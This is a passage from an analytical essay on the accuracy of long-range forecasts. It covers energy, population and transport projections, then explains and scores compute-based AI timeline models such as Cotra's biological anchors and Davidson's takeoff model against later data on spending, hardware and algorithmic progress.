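The assumptions were often out of date from the start. Ascher called this "assumption drag", which Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, define as the continued use of assumptions after data have contradicted them. American population projections are an example. The baby boom peaked in the late 1950s, but figures in *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* show that the Census Bureau's 1960 projection overestimated growth over the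 next twenty years by 0.52 percentage points a year, enough to make the projected population 11 percent too high by the end of that period. The 1970 projection was still too high by 0.28 points a year over fifteen years. The chapter attributes these errors partly to expert judgement, which lagged several years behind changes in fertility.

Forecasters can also notice a change but adjust their projections too little. The last official projection before the 1973 oil embargo put American energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules. By 1975 one of its authors had lowered it to 172. Actual use was 103, so the revision closed only 30 percent of the gap. The UN's repeated expectation of a recovery in South Korean fertility and the IEA's flat solar projections follow the same pattern.

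Reacting faster doesn't always make forecasts more accurate, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues show with Danish road traffic. Traffic fell after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and forecasters recalibrated their models as if the fall would last. They kept that assumption when traffic boomed in the 1980s, and the average inaccuracy of their forecasts rose from 3 to 55 percent in about ten years. They had updated too readily at first and then too slowly, and at the time nobody could be sure which changes were permanent.

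Some bad assumptions may be deliberate. In the same study of 210 transport projects in 14 countries, forecasts of rail passengers were too high by an average of 106 percent and didn't improve over thirty years. Road forecasts erred in both directions, with actual traffic more than 20 percent below the forecast for 21 percent of projects and more than 20 percent above it for 28 percent. Honest uncertainty could explain the road errors, but it could hardly explain the rail errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that promoters had learned that inflated forecasts get railways approved. The forecasts were for each project's first year of operation, so the length of the forecast period can't be the main reason for the errors.

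### Do assumptions really matter more than method?

In the 1980s, Will Keepin tested a world energy study on which the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, had spent several years and millions of dollars. According to Craig and colleagues, he reproduced its results almost exactly using a hand calculator and some of the main input assumptions, which means the elaborate model had added almost nothing to those assumptions.

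*How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions* (2019) reports that in German growth forecasts, over 75 percent of the squared errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. Removing the assumption errors would cut the typical error from 1.52 to 1.13 percent. Squared error would fall by about 45 percent, so more than half of it would remain. These were annual forecasts, so the structure of the economy had little time to change.

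A 1979 forecast by the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson is a counterexample, at least on a narrow reading of "assumption". They assumed roughly correct energy prices for 2000 but overestimated that year's energy use by 63 percent. Other economists later found that models of this type gave the correct total only if prices were set several times higher than the real ones. The error came from the model's structure, which didn't let technology respond properly to economic conditions.

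Ascher could reply that a fixed relationship between prices and energy use is a core assumption. That reply would be reasonable, but it would make his finding partly true by definition, because almost any failure of a model's structure would then count as a failed assumption. The more useful version of his claim is that forecasters spend too much effort refining calculations and too little checking what they take for granted.

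### Simple against complex models

If method matters less than assumptions, complicated methods should have little advantage. In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers, counting a method as simple if the people using the forecast could understand it. No paper's evidence favoured complexity on balance, and complexity raised the error by an average of 27 percent where they could measure the difference. In a later review, Armstrong and Green recommend 15 relatively simple methods.

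The M competitions, which test rival forecasting methods on the same data series, offer similar evidence. According to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022), sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones in the 2000 competition, and averages of several methods usually beat the individual methods. But sophisticated methods did relatively better on series with less randomness. The competitions also cover forecasts of months or a few years, not decades.

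The demographic evidence is mixed on whether more detailed methods project population better than simple extrapolation. Stanley Smith found that simple extrapolation projected the total populations of American states as accurately as cohort-component models did over 5 to 20 years. John Long compared the Census Bureau's national projections with a constant growth rate, and the constant rate was more accurate in 31 of 51 comparisons. Even if all 51 were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The constant rate was more accurate before 1955 and from 1966 to 1970, and less accurate in the other years. But Keyfitz examined 1,100 projections for many countries and found that the agencies' projections were far more accurate than constant growth.

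Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the forecast. In the National Research Council's tests, assuming constant growth was more accurate than published country projections five and ten years ahead, but less accurate at twenty and thirty. Last year's growth is a good guide over a short period, but over a long one it helps to track ages, because a small generation will have few children, which a constant growth rate doesn't account for.

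Detail about how people use things can reveal a limit in the same way. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr extended a steady exponential rise in the share of American energy used to generate electricity, and projected that it would reach 50 percent by 2000. The actual share was 33 percent. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission instead counted air conditioners. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had one, so new ones would add little demand, and the Commission correctly expected electricity growth to slow. An S-curve adds a ceiling to a simple trend, but the forecaster still has to estimate where the ceiling is. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting such curves.

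Complex models are also necessary for some questions. A pension fund needs the number of people over 80, and a government considering a carbon tax needs a model that contains emissions. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, warns that adding poorly understood parts to a model can add error and make the uncertainty harder to assess. The evidence favours the simplest model that contains the quantity the user's decision depends on and the mechanism most likely to change its trend.

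### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Researchers have scored very few long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from their record. Many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for how hard the questions were. Few studies could show which practices had improved accuracy. The four families in the table publish numbers, so their projections are specific enough to score, but they don't show which practices improved accuracy either.

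*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) likewise describes studies of long-range accuracy as almost non-existent and names only two with data beyond 25 years. It cites a 2013 study in which 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those made eleven or more years ahead. These rates depend on how close a forecast must come to count as a success, so the drop is more informative than the rates themselves.

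In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked specialists and generalists for the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods.

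To give forecasters a fair chance, the study used variables that seldom change. Good raw scores would therefore prove little, since someone who always predicts "no change" will usually be right about borders. The comparison with generalists is better evidence, and it suggests that some knowledge remains useful for 25 years. But expertise didn't help with borders, which also change slowly, and this suggests that a slow-moving subject isn't enough to make expertise useful.

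### Useful without being accurate

Whether a projection must be accurate depends on how it is used. The planners of Bangkok's Skytrain needed an accurate passenger forecast. They expected 2.5 times the actual number of passengers, so the system opened with platforms too long for its trains and many cars standing idle. Craig and colleagues list seven other uses for a long-range energy forecast, including checking data, teaching and political persuasion, and none of the seven requires an accurate prediction.

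People can use such claims to excuse any failure unless someone tests them. One test is whether the projection led its user to a better decision than a simple baseline forecast would have. Craig and colleagues credit scenarios at the oil company Shell with helping its managers respond to the 1973 embargo. The natural check is whether Shell did better than similar companies without such scenarios, and by how much.

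A model may get the dates wrong but identify the variable that matters. It should get credit for this if the modeller named the variable in advance and later outcomes depended on it. Lovins meets this standard fairly well, because he stressed efficiency when most forecasters were extending the growth of demand, and efficiency was the main reason they were wrong. World3 has a weaker claim because, although it drew attention to resources and pollution, Ascher criticises the early Club of Rome models for leaving out technological progress and assuming that nobody would respond to rising pollution or depletion. World3's modellers could add technology to a scenario by hand, but the model didn't project how much technological progress there would be.

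A model can also set bounds on what is possible. A bound is useful if nothing crosses it and it rules out something that people had taken seriously. Physicists in the 1970s used the laws of thermodynamics to calculate the minimum energy that various tasks require, and showed that large savings were possible. Modellers also set lower bounds on solar costs, but they based these on judgement, and actual costs fell below them.

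Influence is a poor measure of usefulness. In a survey of almost 200 American energy experts, supporters and opponents of nuclear power both gave Lovins's work top marks for influence, but supporters gave its analysis the lowest grade available and opponents gave it an A minus. Across 12 studies, quality had little relation to influence. One report became influential partly because people who had worked on it took government posts, where they might have pursued the same policies without it.

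### Projections that change the outcome

A warning can lead people to prevent what it describes. Craig and colleagues even say that a model which fails for this reason has succeeded. That is sometimes right, but a scorer should ask for evidence that people acted because of the warning, that their action changed an input in the model, and that rerunning the model with the changed input gives roughly the observed result.

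Hansen's Scenario B shows why all three matter. Part of its error came from overestimating emissions of halocarbons, which governments restricted. But governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer a year before the paper appeared, so the paper's warning doesn't explain the lower emissions.

Modellers can make the test easier by publishing one projection that assumes action and one that doesn't. World3 had both. If the 1972 warning had averted a collapse, the data should have moved towards the stabilised world scenario, but that scenario fit the data worst overall in the later comparisons. So far, World3's defenders can't explain the absence of a decline by saying that people heeded the warning.

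Projections can also make themselves come true. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) draws on the sociologist Jens Beckert, who argues that the real purpose of economic forecasts is to coordinate what people do. It applies his argument to energy scenarios, which affect the decisions of governments and investors whether or not they are accurate. The California Energy Commission, for example, forecast slower electricity growth, and its analysis eventually shaped state and federal efficiency laws, which reduced demand and led utilities to cancel power plants. The forecast was therefore accurate partly because of its own effects, so a scorer should give it less credit as a prediction.

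The same reasoning makes some failures look worse. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected strong growth in electricity demand to make the case for nuclear plants, and its optimism helped persuade utilities to support early orders. Even with that encouragement, nuclear power fell far short of the projection.

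## How compute-based AI projections are calculated

The older models project a quantity, such as temperature, for a chosen year. A compute-based AI model does the reverse and projects the year when a quantity will reach a chosen threshold. It divides the remaining distance to the threshold by the speed of progress towards it. The distance is harder to estimate than the speed because the modeller has to estimate it before anyone has trained an AI with the stated ability.

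The earliest projections compared computers with the brain by speed alone. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that does what a brain does, and comparing speeds doesn't estimate how much computation it takes to find one.

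### The biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that missing figure. A summary by the research institute Epoch AI defines transformative AI (TAI) as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3 to 30 percent a year. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. She estimated this in six ways, which she called anchors.

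Three of the six anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second, which is the time the network takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The network needs K × P^α training examples, each H subjective seconds long.

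Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP a second and added a factor of ten because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient, so F is 10^16. From the usual ratio of operations to parameters, she estimated P at 3 × 10^14. Her figures for K and α, 1,700 and 0.8, reflect how the need for data grows with the size of a network. If each example lasts one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the result is

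10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38

Her own median for examples of about this length is 10^38. She combined whole probability distributions, so arithmetic on central values doesn't always match her medians this well. For the shortest examples, it gives about 20 times her median. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed changes the threshold about 60-fold, because the estimate affects both F and P.

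### The effective horizon length

Cotra called H the effective horizon length and considered it her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the average amount of data a model must process before a small change to the model shows up as better or worse performance. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company.

She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggests a long horizon. But a shorter horizon might be enough, because human ratings can stand in for distant results and a model could build long arguments from short steps. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes but played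 well in games that last about twenty.

Real training would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction q of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if q is 0.2.

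### Six thresholds and their weights

The other three anchors avoid some of these assumptions. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more data than people do. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on roughly as much text as 100 people would read in their lifetimes.

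The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by all the nervous systems that led to ours. Cotra assumed that, over 10^16 seconds, 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second, as a nematode worm does. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years but cuts the parameter count to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among short genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted they could do so quickly. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of a network's training needs a long horizon.

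| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
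| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10^28 rather than 10^27 because Cotra adjusted for what companies had already tried. She ruled out any threshold below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for the game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of thresholds between 10^23 and 10^27. She reasoned that if transformative AI required so little compute, some company would probably have built it already. The adjustment removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and little from most of the others.

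The weights are judgements, and Cotra says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She took the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and gave an 80 percent chance that it or something requiring less compute would work. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. This is because the anchors that require less compute roughly balance those that require more.

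### When the threshold becomes affordable

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three inputs, which Epoch AI summarises:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.
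- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years, with a limit that depends on the anchor.

Halving the threshold has the same effect as doubling the compute, so the growth rate of effective compute is the product of the three rates. If algorithmic progress halves the threshold every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025 (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32).

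Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on the image benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model. With the 16-month figure, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year.

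The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the threshold distribution at or below the amount of compute affordable that year. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in the 10 percent of cases where the threshold lies beyond the evolution anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that accompanied the release.

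### The gap and the growth rate

A simplified version shows which assumptions matter most. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^35, which is well within the medium-horizon range, leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, the time to close the gap is

years = gap in orders of magnitude / log₁₀ g

Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6-fold a year as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and 10.7-fold as the growth in later data. (The second figure combines 3.6-fold growth in computing with 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, so the number 3.6 appears twice with different meanings.)

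| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close 12 orders of magnitude | Years per extra order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 1.0 |

Starting from 2020, the three rows give dates of roughly 2050, 2042 and 2032. The first is close to Cotra's median, but the constant growth rates used here simplify her report, in which growth is faster before 2025 and slows as each input approaches its limit. For example, once spending reaches 1 percent of GDP, it can grow only as fast as GDP. If GDP grows 3 percent a year, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, and each further order of magnitude takes 3.9 years. A high compute threshold therefore delays the date by more than the simple formula implies.

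Exponential growth turns a huge uncertainty about the threshold into a much smaller one about the date. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, which growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover in 23 years. The formula doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's argument that, over a gap this large, the choice of horizon length matters little compared with algorithmic progress. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a difference of 12.6 years at 3.6-fold growth, while raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold saves 9.9 years.

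### Feedback from AI to research

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy accounts for AI's help with research, which Cotra's model leaves out. It estimates when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

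In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's median estimate is that AI able to do all the tasks needs 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that this is 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI needs to do 20 percent of them, which puts the 20 percent level at 10^32 FLOP. He finds a gap of anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The model fills in the compute requirements between these two levels.

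As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the tasks in software and hardware research. This speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. But each improvement takes more research than the last, and the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest, which restrains this feedback loop. Davidson estimates that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 percent by about 1.8.

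At a steady half an order of magnitude a year, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. If the speed instead rises by 40 percent after each order of magnitude, the four steps take 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 years, or about five in total. Davidson's full model shows a larger effect. With his best-guess inputs, closing the gap takes about 12 years without AI automation and five with it. When he ran the model with many combinations of inputs, the median was three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

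Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 when he applied Cotra's framework with the same distribution of thresholds. The difference is partly due to feedback, but Davidson also allowed more spending on the largest training run and let developers make up for weaker AI by using more computation to run it.

Epoch AI later built GATE, which has a similar design. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE takes its threshold from the biological anchors method and models research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. With its median settings, GATE projects that AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2034.

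### A threshold from imitation

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, starts from scaling laws instead of the brain. These laws relate a language model's training compute to how well it predicts text. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains how they lead to a threshold.

The calculation uses a hypothetical judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. The better the AI predicts human writing, the more text the judge needs to be 90 percent sure. A judge who begins with even odds has to reach odds of nine to one. If each word shifts the logarithm of the odds by 0.001 on average, that takes about ln 9 / 0.001, or 2,200 words. Human judges use evidence less efficiently than a perfect judge, so the modeller multiplies by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 10, a person would need 22,000 words, more than most scientific papers contain. The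 threshold is the training compute at which a typical paper is too short for a human judge to become 90 percent sure.

Epoch AI treats this threshold as an upper bound, since AI could transform science without imitating scientists. It combined the threshold with projections of algorithms, spending and hardware, and got a median date of 2033 for transformative AI. The date depends considerably on the required length of text and on the slowdown factor, which nobody had measured. The method also assumes that an AI whose papers pass for a scientist's is as good at science as the scientist, which is doubtful if a judge can't tell a real experimental result from an invented one.

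### Thresholds from measured performance

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, bases its threshold on the performance of existing AI. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the coders at a leading AI project. The original version starts from task time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The modeller guesses an Automated Coder's time horizon, then extends the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The model adjusts the pace for slower growth in computing and for AI's help with research. It also allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last.

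Cotra's horizon length describes how an AI is trained, while METR's time horizon describes what the finished AI can do. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may complete a programming task that takes a person hours, so it can have a short horizon in Cotra's sense and a long one in METR's. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two measures when it rules out Cotra's short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. If short-horizon training produces AI that can do long tasks, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work on its own.

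Choosing the required time horizon is difficult. For an earlier version of the model, one expert's 80 percent range for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need ran from 16 to 4,000 working hours, according to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. The ends of that range are about eight doublings apart, which would take more than four and a half years at the seven months per doubling that METR first reported.

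Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to set the threshold in August 2026. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version, the time left is

months = D × log₂[(U\* − 1) / (U − 1)]

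where D is the doubling time in months, U is the present uplift and U\* is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates are 5 months, 2 and 20, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The result depends more on the present uplift than on the threshold, U\*. Raising U\* from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. A METR study found a present uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. The formula gives 33 months for an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months for an uplift of 4. The employees probably overestimated their uplift, while METR thinks its own figures are too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

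The other new method uses revenue. In a crude example from the 2025 document, leading AI companies' revenue starts at about $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The document also notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. This agreement is modest support, since the same forecasters chose the settings and the methods share the rest of the model.

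### What each model dates

The median dates can't be compared directly because the models date different events.

| Model | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | A developer can afford to train transformative AI | 2052 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI, through science | 2033 |
| GATE | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2034 |
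| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2032 |

An Automated Coder might still be poor at choosing experiments, and most of the economy's tasks aren't coding. The AI Futures Model therefore has later milestones, including a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers in the field obsolete, and artificial superintelligence. A superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues also reworded the first milestone, so an Automated Coder is now an AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers.

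AI may also be able to do a task years before companies use it for that task. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. He thought companies would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, provided the AI did what people intended.

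## Scoring the biological anchors report and Davidson's model

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the dates these models give. But there are now six years of data on their inputs. A scorer can compare the assumed growth in spending, hardware and algorithms with actual growth, then rerun the models with the observed rates, as evaluators do with old climate projections that assumed the wrong emissions.

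John Crox did this for Davidson's model in 2025, using newer estimates from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander relied on Crox's work in his 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, published on Astral Codex Ten. The two give different figures for the growth projected in the original models, and Alexander attributes more to the corrected growth rates than Crox's results support.

### Spending, hardware and training time

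The table gives each input as a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40 percent a year. The Cotra column shows her rates from 2025 onwards, and the next column shows the original settings of the online version of Davidson's model.

| Input | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | just above 1 | 1.35–1.6 |
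| Physical computation | 1.9 | about 2 | 3.6–4.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7–12 |

Crox reports that Davidson's model projected effective compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the model's settings confirm this. World output grows by 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on computing by 19 percent, and the share of computing used for training by 55 percent. Together these multiply spending on training by 1.9 a year (1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55). Better algorithms multiply that by about 1.23, and slow hardware improvement and population growth account for the rest.

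Alexander's figure for expected growth, 3.6, is harder to trace. He gives the same number for the actual growth in physical computation, so it may be a slip. He also writes that the models had algorithms improving by 30 percent a year. A total of 3.6 would then require physical computation to grow 2.8-fold a year, well above the long-run rate in either model. Alexander's figure could describe Cotra's projection for the years before 2025, when she expected spending to rise faster, but 2.5 is the better figure for the long run.

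Of Cotra's inputs, her forecast of the price of computation scored best. On a logarithmic scale, her rate has a skill score of 0.92 relative to a forecast of no change if hardware improved by 35 percent a year, and 0.59 if it improved by 60 percent. She had called her price forecasts the estimates in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not consulted hardware experts.

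Alexander considers both models close on spending too, and credits them with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. That is generous to Davidson's settings. Their skill score is about 0.7, but errors in a growth rate compound, so after five years they would underestimate spending by a factor of four to five. Cotra's rate of 1.4 only starts in 2025, so it has barely been tested, but it may also prove too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Cotra's rates for spending and price together imply 1.9-fold growth.

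A scorer also has to decide which spending to count. Cotra projected spending on a single training run, which isn't comparable to total investment because the largest run takes only a small part of a developer's budget. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

The same problem affects the length of training runs. Cotra's spending input already accounts for longer runs, because she projected the cost of the whole run, and a run that lasts twice as long on rented chips costs twice as much. Alexander lists run length as an input missing from both models, since a developer can get more computation from the same chips by running them for longer. Counting it separately in Cotra's case would exaggerate her error.

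Other forecasters did no better with these inputs, and expecting slow growth was evidently common at the time. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records, forecast several of the same quantities. Some of their forecasts were already wrong by 2023, even though they came two years after Cotra's and were for an earlier date. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35 percent chance that transformative AI will be affordable by 2070, compared with about 46 percent by 2050 with her own inputs.

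### Why algorithmic progress was the largest miss

The image-classifier study that Cotra relied on was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it performed as well as AlexNet. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. They estimated that the computation needed halved every 16 months, which means that efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year.

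The same paper also reported that the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. One of her colleagues thought that a 2013 survey of six fields implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed a slower rate, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her final halving times ranged from 2 years for the most demanding anchors to 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor.

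Epoch AI's estimate of threefold growth a year corresponds to a halving time of seven or eight months. Measured against that estimate on a logarithmic scale, Cotra's input of about 1.3-fold growth a year has a skill score of 0.24 relative to a "no change" baseline and −0.44 relative to a baseline that extends the image-classifier trend. About 70 percent of her error was already in the image-classifier trend, and her assumption of slower progress added the other 30 percent.

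Alexander explains this by citing later research, which found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so little improvement was left to find. The size of the training run may matter too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A study that trains every system only to AlexNet's 2012 performance would miss most of that gain.

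Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve by 2100, allowing a total gain of two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. At threefold a year, algorithms gain two orders of magnitude in 4.2 years and three in 6.3. On Epoch AI's figures, developers have already exceeded the smallest limit and nearly reached the next, about 75 years early. Energy modellers made a similar mistake when they set floors on the cost of solar panels. The comparison between Epoch AI's figures and Cotra's limits isn't exact, because her limits apply to the compute needed to train a transformative model, and nobody has trained one.

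Davidson's input was too low for a different reason. His model calculates algorithmic progress by raising the annual growth factor of research effort to the power 1.25. In the original settings, effort grows by 18 percent a year, so algorithmic progress is 1.23-fold a year (1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23). To reproduce Epoch AI's threefold growth, Crox had to make research effort grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0).

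The share of the total error due to algorithms depends on which expected growth rate one accepts. With Alexander's figures of 3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold observed, algorithms account for 77 percent of the error in effective compute, again on a logarithmic scale. With the 2.5-fold and 12-fold figures in Crox's update, algorithms account for a little over half and physical computation for nearly as much.

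### Anthropic's disclosure

All of these scores treat Epoch AI's estimates as correct, but developers usually keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released some of its own figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less.

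*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports the company's clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. A reply there points out that "most" means the largest models could have used more. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' totals may be higher.

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. A model trained with 10^26 in 2026 implies that physical computation grew at most 3.2-fold a year. That is below Epoch AI's range of 3.6 to 4.6 but far above Cotra's and Davidson's long-run rates. If outsiders overestimated the computation behind models whose performance they could see, they probably underestimated how much algorithms contributed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also attributes most of the recent growth in capability to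 algorithmic progress. The disclosure makes Cotra's and Davidson's models look a little better on physical computation and worse on algorithms.

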